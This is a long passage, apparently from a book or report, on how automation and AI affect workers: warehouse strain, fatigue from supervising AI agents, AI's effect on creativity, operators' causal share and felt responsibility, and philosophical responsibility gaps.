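Warehouse work is also dangerous for reasons other than robots. During Prime Day in 2019, Amazon's warehouses had more than 10 recordable injuries per 100 workers, over twice the industry average, according to an interim report by the US Senate's health and labour committee (HELP). Amazon denies that it systematically underreports injuries, and told Fortune (2024) that its recordable rate had fallen by 28% since 2019. An internal Amazon team, Project Soteria, proposed ways to reduce injuries, but the committee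 found no evidence that the company had adopted them.

### The strain of watching machines

Monitoring takes continuous mental effort, even though the operator hardly moves. Operators have to remember what a fault looks like, compare each new reading with that memory, and keep their minds from wandering. Manual work prompts the next action and shows when it is safe to relax, but someone monitoring gets few prompts and can't safely relax because a fault could appear at any time. The fall in attention during a long watch may therefore reflect tiredness as well as boredom. Knowing that they may be blamed for a missed fault can add to operators' strain.

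Supervising a machine is also more stressful when its next move is hard to predict. Kowalski (2025), in *Unfulfilled*, cites research by Stubbs and colleagues in which people grew more stressed when they could not make sense of a robot's decisions. The Yokkaichi operators who phoned to ask whether they could stop the control program may have felt a similar stress.

Unlike an operator waiting for a rare fault, a person who supervises several AI agents is interrupted often, even though the agents do more of the work. If each agent needs a decision every 20 minutes, five agents need one every four minutes on average. Each time, the person has to recall a different task, including what the agent was trying to do and what it has already changed.

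Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that researchers from BCG and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about this kind of fatigue. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point had mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond their mental capacity. People who used multiple tools or oversaw multiple agents were most at risk. They described a "buzzing" feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches. The researchers also link the fatigue to more errors and a greater intention to quit.

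The survey shows that some people blame AI for their exhaustion, but not how much of it AI causes. The question named AI as the cause and covered any past occurrence, so people could answer yes because of one bad afternoon. The most affected people were often enthusiastic early adopters whom others saw as high performers, and they may have been working harder than their colleagues anyway. The researchers also say that fatigue can fall when AI takes over routine or repetitive tasks. To separate these effects, an employer could randomly vary how many AI agents people supervise and measure their errors and tiredness at the end of the day.

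### Demands and control

Two people can face equally heavy demands at work but feel different amounts of strain. Robert Karasek's demand-control model, published in 1979, attributes the difference to how much control each person has. Demands are how hard and fast a person has to work. Control combines the authority to make decisions with the chance to use and develop skills. The model predicts the most strain when demands are high and control is low.

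| | Little control | Much control |
|---|---|---|
| **High demands** | High strain: a picker who must keep up with a machine | Active: a surgeon |
| **Low demands** | Passive: a guard watching a quiet entrance | Low strain: a repairer with few jobs and a free choice of order |

Control helps because people can adjust the work to how they feel. A surgeon's tasks are risky and urgent, but the surgeon can decide how to handle each one. A picker whose software assigns the next item and times each pick can't slow down when tired or leave an awkward shelf for later. Replacing a manual system with such software can increase strain even if the target stays the same. The automation at Yokkaichi would move the operators' job towards the passive corner, though not all the way, because they can still stop the program.

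Algorithmic management is software that assigns, times and evaluates work. Kowalski studied a physical version at a US online retailer he calls Sigma. He surveyed 1,506 hourly workers in 16 warehouses, which used robots, conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts to collect orders. The robots set the route, haul the goods and show workers their productivity in real time. New order pickers need about an hour of training to work with the robots, compared with several weeks for the other methods.

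Kowalski put the answers on a common scale that can be read as running from 0 to 100, and adjusted for pay, age, department and other differences. Workers in robotic warehouses rated their decision authority about 7 points lower than workers in cart warehouses did, the variety and learning in their work 6 points lower, and their job security 7 points lower. They did not report significantly different mental or physical demands. Sigma's productivity standards were similar across the three technologies, so its workers seem to have lost control over their work without the faster pace that Amazon workers describe.

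Conveyor warehouses scored about the same as robotic ones, which should have scored worse if algorithms were the main problem. The loss of control may come from having to wait for a machine and stay where it delivers the work, which is a much older problem.

Sigma did not assign the technologies at random, but the warehouses belonged to one company and did the same kind of work. The conclusions also held when Kowalski left out people who had worked in the robotic warehouses before the robots arrived. The survey could not include anyone who had already quit. All the answers were self-reported, and Kowalski measured physical demands with a single question about how much energy people had left after work. He concludes that robots are associated with greater strain and lower wellbeing, but he did not measure illness, sleep or injuries.

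The result for decision authority is also firmer than the one for job satisfaction, because decision authority was lower in the robotic warehouses with or without the adjustments. Satisfaction was slightly higher in the robotic warehouses than in the cart warehouses before the adjustments (6.94 compared with 6.84 out of 10), but 6 points lower after them. Workers in the robotic warehouses were older and slightly better paid, and both age and pay were associated with higher satisfaction.

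Injury records count cases that need more than first aid, so they would miss most of what these workers describe. A worker can be tense, isolated or worn out without ever needing that level of treatment. A robot that takes over both the lifting and the decisions can therefore reduce recorded injuries while increasing strain. A factory robot can also protect the workers who keep their jobs while making others worry about losing theirs.

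Employers have some control over the second effect. Some of Sigma's robots travel through the warehouse with the worker or between workers, while others bring shelves to a small workstation that the worker can't leave. Workers at the fixed stations reported physical demands 8 points higher and support from colleagues 7 points lower than those working with travelling robots. George Mason University's summary of the Amazon research recommends rotating tasks and setting realistic targets. Strains rise seasonally, which is a reason to start with the targets for the busiest weeks.

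## Whether working with machines makes people more or less creative

A warehouse picker whose software chooses every item has little room to try anything new. Office workers who use generative AI usually have more room, because the tool offers them ideas and they decide which to use. Whether this makes them more creative depends partly on what researchers measure.

### Measuring creativity

Researchers generally call an idea creative if it is both novel and useful. They can count a person's ideas, ask judges to rate each one for novelty and usefulness, and calculate how similar the ideas of different people are. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) describes the usual tests. In the alternate uses task, people think of unconventional uses for an object such as a brick. In other tests, they write a short story, propose a new product or list the consequences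 of an improbable event.

To measure resemblance, researchers often use software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose each story gets only two numbers, one for how much it is about the sea and one for how much it is about family. Stories scored (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a similarity of 6/10, or 0.6. If both writers take up the same suggestion and their scores become (3, 2) and (2, 3), the similarity rises to 12/13, or about 0.92. The group's score is the average similarity over all pairs of stories. Real software uses far more numbers, and their meanings are not this simple, so a high score can reflect a shared style as well as a shared idea.

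A group's ideas can become more alike even while each person's ideas improve. Suppose a company asks 100 employees for one product idea each. Without AI, they come up with 60 different ideas, each with an independent 2% chance of becoming a hit. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or 70%. With AI, each idea has a 3% chance, but there are only 20 different ideas, so the chance of at least one hit falls to 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. Each of the 20 ideas would need about a 6% chance to bring the total back to 70%. But an employee who needs only a decent slogan loses little if someone at another company has a similar one.

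### Starting points and fixation

New ideas often combine things that people already know. A language model can supply facts from fields the user has never studied and more starting points than the user would think of alone. It can also take over routine work, which leaves the user time for a hard problem or a break from it.

People who have seen one solution can find it hard to think of a very different one. This effect, called fixation, can lead users to produce variations on the machine's suggestion. Users who always begin with a suggestion also get less practice at coming up with ideas themselves.

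Fixation makes a group's ideas alike when the machine also gives people similar suggestions, as language models tend to do. If 100 people each fixated on a different suggestion, the group would still have 100 different ideas. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people and from AI in five datasets and found that the AI's ideas were less varied in all of them, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. In three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev, described in *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), human-written essays added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by OpenAI's GPT-4 did.

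### Better stories that were more alike

In an early experiment with 293 people (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), some writers got plot ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated their stories as more creative, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extends this experiment with 300 plots that the AI wrote while taking on ten different personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those of people working alone, with some evidence of greater variety among writers who saw only one plot. This supports the idea that people converge because they draw on the same source. But someone has to set up the different personas, and people who type similar requests into the same chatbot will not get this variety.

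### What the meta-analyses find

Holzner and colleagues combined experiments on both quality and diversity. *Uneven Gains of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Creativity Enhancement* covers more studies of quality. The newest analysis of diversity is de Rooij and Biskjaer's *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026). Its conference version, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), gives the size of the effect. The table shows each effect in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals where available.

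| Analysis | Outcome | Effect sizes combined | Effect of working with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holzner and colleagues | Quality | 21 | +0.27 (0.02 to 0.53) |
| *Uneven Gains* | Quality | 141 | +0.54 (0.27 to 0.81) |
| Holzner and colleagues | Diversity | 6 | −0.86 (−1.33 to −0.40) |
| de Rooij and Biskjaer | Diversity | 61 | −0.33 |

If scores follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.27 means that the average person with AI does better than about 61% of people without it. An effect of 0.54 raises that to about 71%. Holzner and colleagues found that laypeople benefited (+0.65), while academics and business professionals showed no detectable gain. *Uneven Gains* also reports larger benefits for non-experts, along with possible publication bias, where studies with positive results are more likely to be published. Most of the experiments in Holzner's analysis used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are much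 weaker than current models, so experts may gain more today.

The newer estimate of lost diversity deserves more weight because it combines ten times as many results. It is smaller, possibly because it covers a wider mix of tasks. De Rooij and Biskjaer found that ideas converged more when a task restricted the topic than when people could suggest almost anything. Holzner's few diversity results came from tasks such as story writing, business ideas and research proposals.

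Both estimates come from a narrow set of working arrangements. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most experiments a person writes and the AI makes suggestions. An agent that writes most of the text, with a person contributing at one stage, could have a different effect.

### A week at a consulting firm

*How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with people doing their normal jobs. In August 2023, the researchers gave ChatGPT accounts to a random half of 250 employees at a Chinese technology consulting firm. About a week later, supervisors who did not know about the experiment rated how creative each employee had been. Two outside judges also rated the employees' answers to a question about protecting privacy at work.

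| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Without AI | With AI | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, rated by supervisors | 3.05 | 4.14 | 1.25 |
| Novelty, rated by outside judges | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness, rated by outside judges | 2.87 | 3.15 | 0.33 |

The supervisors saw a much larger gain than the judges did. The supervisors had a week's work to assess instead of one answer, but they may also have mistaken faster or more polished work for creativity. The judges' ratings fit the meta-analyses better, though the gain they showed in usefulness was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for differences between employees and their jobs.

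Sun and colleagues think AI helped by giving employees useful information and more freedom to switch tasks or take breaks. Employees with AI did report having more of both. But by the paper's estimates, these resources account for only 0.14 of the 0.84-point gain in supervisors' ratings, about a sixth.

Employees got more of these resources from AI if they monitored their own thinking, for example by checking whether an approach was working. AI raised the resources score by 1.01 points among employees who did this more than most (one standard deviation above average). The score rose by 0.26 points among those one standard deviation below average, but that increase could be due to chance.

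It is less clear that self-monitoring made AI more useful for creativity itself. Added together, the paper's estimates imply that AI raised judges' novelty ratings more for employees who monitored their thinking, but raised supervisors' ratings by about the same amount for everyone. Employees also rated their own thinking habits, and did so after the week with AI. Sun and colleagues recommend training people in these habits, which may well help, but their experiment did not test this.

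### Ideas after the tool is gone

Sun and colleagues did not test what happened once employees lost access to AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis suggests that people's ideas may remain more alike after they stop using it. The researchers told PsyPost that this was a possible "rub-off" effect and that the evidence was preliminary (*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*).

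If the effect is real, people may simply remember the AI's suggestions, or have learned from it what a good answer looks like, rather than have become worse at thinking of ideas. A lack of practice would be more likely to lead to fewer or less novel ideas. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people an unrelated task several weeks later and measuring the number, novelty and similarity of their ideas. People who lost their AI assistant partway through fraction problems did worse than those who never had one, but those problems had correct answers, so the result may not apply to creative work.

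### Scientists with more hypotheses than they can test

More ideas are of limited use to people who cannot test them. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

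A laboratory whose scientists think of 15 hypotheses a month but can test only ten will have 60 left over after a year. The extra five a month help only if the scientists can tell which ten are the most promising. A growing backlog therefore shows that scientists have more ideas than they can test, but not that the ideas are any better.

The scientists also reported getting more insights from other fields, which should help them find new combinations, but they reported a shift towards safer questions too. Researchers at Google, which sells AI tools, led the study. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users.

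Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring a field, but when developing a specific research question, they usually brought their own idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. If many scientists use the same system, asking it what to investigate could narrow the range of research more than asking it to refine or evaluate their own ideas, though the study did not measure this.

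The widely quoted 2024 paper on AI and materials scientists is not reliable evidence on this question. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned it in 2025, saying it had no confidence in the data, according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

### Operators who improvise

Operators also have to be inventive when their equipment does not suit the job. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a study by Cook and Woods of operating-room staff who had to use a new monitoring system during heart surgery. The staff worked out their own set-up routine so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Before each operation, technicians connected, labelled and zeroed the sensors, and moved the readings they needed into a special window to create what the staff called the "normal" screen.

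Hollnagel and Dekker distinguish work as imagined, which is how designers and managers expect people to do a job, from work as done. The two always differ because nobody can foresee every situation, so operators adapt. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that human factors specialists have too often treated this variability as a fault to remove through training, procedures or automation, and that few of those measures would work if operators did not adapt. They also cite evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it when the rule's author did not anticipate the situation.

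Automation can limit such adaptation. A conventional machine accepts only the inputs its designers defined, so an operator with a better idea may have no way to enter it. Staff can also lack permission, like the pharmacy assistants who knew how to fix the dispensing robot but were not allowed to.

Standard procedures are also valuable because they can protect people who do not know the reasons for them. A 737-300 pilot who always disconnects the autothrottle before aborting a takeoff is safe even without knowing its modes. Procedures also pass on lessons from accidents that most operators will never experience, and they let a colleague notice when someone has skipped a step. Someone who improvises a fix can disable a safeguard they did not know about.

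Examples alone are not enough to decide how much freedom operators should have. People remember improvisations that worked, while investigators may record one that failed as a breach of procedure. A fair comparison would require counting how often operators depart from procedure in ordinary work and recording what happens each time, including when nothing goes wrong.

Hollnagel and Dekker want employers to keep variability within acceptable limits by finding out why people work as they do, and suggest asking staff what gets in their way. A good workaround can then become part of the standard. For example, the operating-room staff's screen could become a saved setting, so technicians would not have to rebuild it each time. This would also reduce the chance of a mistake.

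Operators who no longer run a process by hand may discover fewer improvements like this because they have fewer chances to try something and see the effect. The machine may find some instead, as the control program at Yokkaichi did when it moved valves in unexpected ways.

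## How much of the outcome is the operator's doing, and how responsible operators feel

The operating-room staff who set up their own screen before each operation clearly affected how the work went. It is harder to say how much influence an inspector has when a machine has already checked every part, even if the inspector makes the final decision. Douer and Meyer devised a way to measure this influence, the inspector's causal responsibility.

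### Measuring the operator's share

The measure uses entropy, which describes how unpredictable something is. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. A certain event carries none, and an event with a one-in-eight chance carries three bits. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes:

H(X) = sum of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If an inspector rejects 10% of parts, each decision has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "accept" will be right nine times out of ten. If the inspector accepts everything, the entropy is zero.

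Let X be the inspector's decision and Y the machine's output. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains for someone who already knows the output. The operator's share is

share = H(X|Y) / H(X), where H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y)

and H(X,Y) is the entropy of the decision and the output taken together. A share of 0 means that the output is enough to predict every decision. A share of 1 means that it doesn't help at all.

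Suppose a machine checks 1,000 parts and flags 100 of them.

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 99 | 901 | 1,000 |

The four combinations have an entropy of 0.589 bits and the flags alone have 0.469, so 0.120 bits remain. Dividing this by the entropy of the inspector's decisions, 0.466 bits, gives a share of about 26%. If the inspector instead rejects 99 flagged parts and one unflagged part, only 0.019 bits remain out of the decisions' 0.469, and the share falls to about 4%.

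The share measures an inspector's influence on the outcome, not care or skill. The calculation doesn't depend on which parts were really faulty, so an inspector who ignores the flags and rejects one part in ten at random gets a share of 100%. An inspector who examines every part carefully and agrees with the machine each time gets 0%, as does one who approves its verdicts without looking.

The share is also an average over many decisions, and it assumes stable conditions. If the machine is updated or the inspector gets tired, a single figure for the month will mix different situations. Douer and Meyer suggest recalculating the share at intervals to see whether it settles.

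They also calculated the share for an ideally rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has the same priorities. Their example is a weapon that classifies targets. The operator's share drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, and is close to zero once it is more than triple. When the two are equally good, the share is 40% to 60% if both are accurate and 60% to 80% if both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see.

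In this model, the operator's share of the outcome is the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless someone stops it. The model leaves out time pressure, which could matter a great deal. But it shows that a rule requiring human approval can leave the person with almost no influence.

### A tank of milk

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the measure to an Israeli dairy. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control room operator starts an automatic cleaning cycle. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and cleaning a full tank ruins the milk. An operator who doubts an alert can walk to the tank, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes.

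Operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank was full 90% of the time. But false alerts are so rare that an operator who gets an alert and thinks the tank is full will still be wrong about 444 times in 445. Cleaning a full tank costs 5,040 shekels on average and a needless check costs 750, so the expected cost of obeying the alert is about 11 shekels, compared with 748 for checking. The best policy is always to obey, so the operator's share is zero. Managers at the dairy nevertheless held the operator fully responsible for a ruined tank.

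The result of zero assumes that every doubt is equally reliable. An operator who filled the tank ten minutes ago may be far more than 90% sure that it is full. If that memory is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that the tank is full rises to about 20%. Checking then becomes the better choice, and ignoring the memory would be a mistake.

An average of zero also seems odd on the day the alert is wrong, because the operator pressed the button that ruined the milk. Douer and Meyer describe an older measure for single events. It gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's action to decide the outcome. If the operator had not pressed the button, the milk would have survived, so N is 0 and the score is 1. The average is more useful for judging how the dairy divides the work, while the older measure is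 more useful for reconstructing one accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) has since added retrospective measures, two of which cover a single interaction.

### Inspectors who trusted themselves too much

Real operators may not behave like the ideal one. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) had 60 students act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were longer on average. A red or green square showed an automated aid's classification of the item, and students learned after each decision whether they had been right.

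The researchers made the task easy for half of the students and hard for the rest by changing how much the lengths of sound and defective items overlapped. Every student worked with both a good aid, which caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of sound items, and a poor one, which caught 69% and wrongly flagged 31%. Students then rated their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's task | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
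|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The model's predictions were fairly close except in the last row. Students with the hard task and the good aid should have left almost everything to the aid, but they kept overruling it. Their combined sensitivity (d′) was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better by always following it. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's.

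This is the opposite of the radiologists' automation bias, possibly because the students saw the aid make mistakes from the start, whereas the first ten suggestions the radiologists received were all correct. A larger human share in the outcome doesn't guarantee a better result. An employer who increased these students' influence would have shipped more defective items or scrapped more good ones.

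In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard task with each of two equally sensitive aids. One was set to match their priorities. The other flagged items far more readily, catching 99.6% of defects but also flagging 65% of sound items. The model predicts that the operator's share rises from 12% with the first aid to 73% with the second, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. The students had good reason to doubt the second aid's red light, because only about half of the items it flagged were defective. But they also gave too little weight to its green light, which was right 99% of the time.

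In both experiments, students felt they had contributed more when their measured share was larger. However, this feeling depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. If a high opinion of an aid causes people to feel they contributed less, an employer who praises a new system could make staff feel less responsible even if they work exactly as before.

These ratings come from questions about how much students had used the aid and whether they could have done as well without it, so they measure a sense of contribution more than blame. Students also rated whether a human using the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". Those with the hard task and the good aid rated this 4.3 on average, well above the 2.5 for their own contribution. The questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but people may not regard a small contribution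 as a full excuse. The participants were mostly engineering students doing a simple task, and they lost only points and a better chance at a small prize when they made a mistake.

People may also feel little immediate connection to results they tell a computer to produce. In the experiments in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026), participants had no instinctive sense of agency over the outcomes of their commands. Earlier studies found the same when people instructed another person, so delegation in general may be the cause. A supervisor who lacks this feeling can still conclude on reflection that they caused the result.

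### Overseeing a drone with fewer choices

An employer can reduce mistakes by removing an operator's worst options. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects operators' sense of responsibility with 274 people who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten short videos of flights in which something went wrong, such as bad weather, and an alarm sounded. Ten seconds after the alarm, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

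A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving participants six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on their group. In the first nine drone flights, it never removed the right action. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how strongly they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone."

People with two, four or six options felt about equally responsible. Those with only one option felt less responsible, saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, and felt they had understood less about it. Only this group made more accurate and faster decisions. Cutting the options from six to two therefore did not detectably reduce felt responsibility or improve accuracy or speed. The groups had only about 70 people each, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

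The gain in accuracy is unsurprising because the AI had already found the answer and participants only had to click on it. A human overseer is most useful when the AI is wrong, and this experiment gave people no good way to correct it. They could reject every action, but that left the drone's problem unsolved, and they did so less than 2% of the time.

Nobody in any group could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, yet people with several options felt more responsible for it. That was reasonable, because they could not know that the other actions would have failed too. But an employer could use the same effect to make operators feel responsible, by giving them a second button that does nothing useful. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that they should not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight.

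Participants who felt less responsible did not clearly assign more responsibility to anyone else. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar in all groups. According to the paper's summary, ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not change either, but the results show a difference between the group with one option and the group with six. Participants were new to this work and knew that no real drone would crash. Professional overseers might feel responsible for having accepted the job under such conditions.

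### Control and knowledge

How responsible operators feel can differ, in either direction, from how much they are at fault. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) draws on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza to spell out the control and knowledge that blame requires. The person must know the relevant facts, be able to decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

Suppose a vision system inspects brake parts and fails to flag one with a fine crack. The inspector accepts the part, the brake fails, and a driver is hurt. Whether the inspector deserves blame depends on the circumstances:

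- If the crack was visible and he had time to look, he had both control and knowledge. The missing flag is a poor excuse.
- If the crack showed up only on an X-ray image that the machine analysed and he never saw, he lacked knowledge.
- If the conveyor belt gave him two seconds per part and he had no authority to stop it, he lacked control.

The inspector's causal share could be 4% in all three cases, so the measure doesn't determine whether he deserves blame. But a share near zero gives an investigator a reason to ask whether the inspector had any information of his own and whether anyone expected him to use it.

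Ignorance is not always an excuse either. If the inspector skipped the training that would have taught him to recognise such cracks, he could be at fault for skipping it, even though he saw nothing wrong with the part.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argues that with some machines, nobody meets these conditions. Normally, a manufacturer passes control to the operator through the operating manual, which states what the machine will do. The operator is then responsible for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it has a defect. Sometimes nobody is at fault and society accepts the loss, as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay.

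A machine that keeps learning in use stops behaving as its manual describes. Matthias describes a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and makes an executive wait half an hour and miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. It also learns by trial and error, so it has to make some errors to improve. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame people for what such machines do, and that society is unlikely to give the machines up. He calls the result a responsibility gap.

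In the brake factory, the vision system might learn from the inspector's decisions. He has trouble seeing one kind of crack, so he accepts parts that have it, and over several months the system stops flagging them. Neither he nor the manufacturer intends this or notices it happening. On Matthias's view, it would be unjust to blame either of them for the driver's injury.

But people could have seen the danger without predicting this particular crack. The manufacturer knew that the system would change and could have recommended a monthly test with cracked parts, and the employer could have run one without being told. Matthias concedes that a seller may be responsible for failing to advertise a machine's dangers, but treats this as a separate question. He also thinks that a known error rate doesn't help, because it can't guarantee how the machine will behave. That seems too strict, because a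 driver who speeds past a school deserves blame for the risk even if he could not have known which child he would hit.

Matthias's argument is more convincing when everyone has taken reasonable precautions and harm still follows. He is also right that adding a human supervisor is not always possible. One of his examples is a cancer-detection program for rural areas that have no experienced pathologist. A hospital that could provide an expert to check every result would not need the program.

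### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that Matthias describes only one of several problems. The table applies their four gaps to the brake factory.

| Gap | What is missing | At the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The manufacturer, employer and inspector all have a good excuse |
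| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons to other people | The inspector can tell the driver only that the machine did not flag the part |
| Public accountability | A public body that can justify its decision to citizens | Arises only if, say, a government safety agency relies on a vendor's secret software |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to carry it out | Engineers think only about speed, or the inspector gives in to pressure not to stop the line |

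Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the system recorded why it passed each part, the inspector could give the driver a better explanation, but there might still be nobody to blame. The last gap especially matters to an employer because it exists before any accident, while there is still time to fix it.

None of the four requires machine learning. A large organisation can produce a harmful result through many small contributions, with no single person at fault for the whole. AI can make this worse by adding contributors, such as software suppliers and the people who provided the data, and by making it harder to see what each did.

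Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reject both Matthias's position, which they call fatalism, and the view that there is no real problem, which they call deflationism. The most careful defenders of deflationism, Simpson and Müller, point out that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody was at fault. Society accepts this if engineers have reduced the risk as far as is feasible and shared it fairly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas people still disagree about what it means for AI.

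That objection is more serious for some machines than for others. The brake factory could set a maximum miss rate, test the system on parts with known cracks, and repeat the test after every update. An agent that does many kinds of office work is much harder to test this way, because nobody can collect examples of everything it might get wrong.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's own answer is "meaningful human control", which means designing people's jobs and the technology together so that the whole system responds to human reasons and suits human abilities. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes two requirements from earlier work on this idea. "Tracking" means that the system responds to people's moral reasons. At the factory, the system's threshold should reflect that a cracked brake is far worse than a wasted part. "Tracing" means that one can follow the chain of control back to a responsible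 person. If the inspector is not at fault, that person may be a designer who did not understand the system properly.

### Who can still be answerable

*Human-controllable AI* treats the division of responsibility between operators and designers as open to debate. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap a mirage, arguing that current AI systems can't bear responsibility, so all of it stays with people. It holds designers responsible for how they built the system, the organisations that deploy it for the setting and the performance pressure, and operators for checking its output.

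The premise may be right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A sandstorm can't bear responsibility either, and that doesn't make someone on Earth responsible for the loss of the Mars vehicle. The division of duties is more useful than the argument for it. The manufacturer, employer and inspector can each fail in their own duty, even if none of them could have predicted the crack. But the inspector's duty to check is fair only if he is able to check, and he isn't if the crack is visible only on an X-ray he never sees.

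Other philosophers separate being answerable from deserving blame. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) lists several of these replies to Matthias. Tigard emphasises forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should put things right. Goetze argues that people can have vicarious responsibility for harm they are closely tied to. *The Accountability Horizon* itself reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It sets out a proof that accountability is impossible under certain formal conditions, which applies to a factory only if the factory meets those conditions. For health care, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose sharing responsibility among those involved.

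On views like these, the inspector might owe the injured driver an honest account of what happened and an effort to help the factory change its procedure, even if he did nothing wrong. His employer might owe much more, because it chose the machine and profited from it. This seems a fair way to treat people after an accident, but it does not entirely replace blame because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out, people who can always avoid blame have less reason to be careful.

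Sharing responsibility can also lead everyone to assume that someone else will act. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on people who work with drone swarms in disasters, recommends assigning responsibility to specific roles in design, deployment and later review. Otherwise, blame tends to fall on the operator closest to the machine, whom Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

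The brake factory could decide in advance who sets the threshold, who retests the system after an update and who may stop the line. It could give the inspector a short list of defects to look for and enough time to look for them. He would then be responsible for those checks, but not for every part the machine passes. But if a proper check takes ten seconds and the belt allows two, whoever set the belt's speed is more responsible than the inspector, even if the check is assigned to him on paper.

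## How other people assign blame between operator and machine

If a cracked brake part gets past the inspector and a driver is hurt, the driver, newspaper readers and perhaps a jury will judge who is to blame. They will soon learn that the inspector accepted the part, but they may never hear that the conveyor belt gave him only two seconds to look at it.

### Causation, duty and capacity

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) presents the path model, in which people assign blame by answering a series of questions. People who learn of a harmful event first ask whether someone caused it, then whether that person did so intentionally. If the harm was intentional, the amount of blame depends on the person's reasons. If it was unintentional, people ask whether the person should have prevented it (duty) and could have prevented it (capacity). The order matters because intention,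 for example, is irrelevant if nobody caused the event (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2012).

The model describes how people blame others, not how they ought to. In the brake factory, the inspector's approval let the part through, and catching cracks was his duty. The model therefore predicts that how much people blame him will depend mainly on whether they think he could have seen the crack. Outsiders tend to know least about whether he could, because that depends on details such as the speed of the belt.

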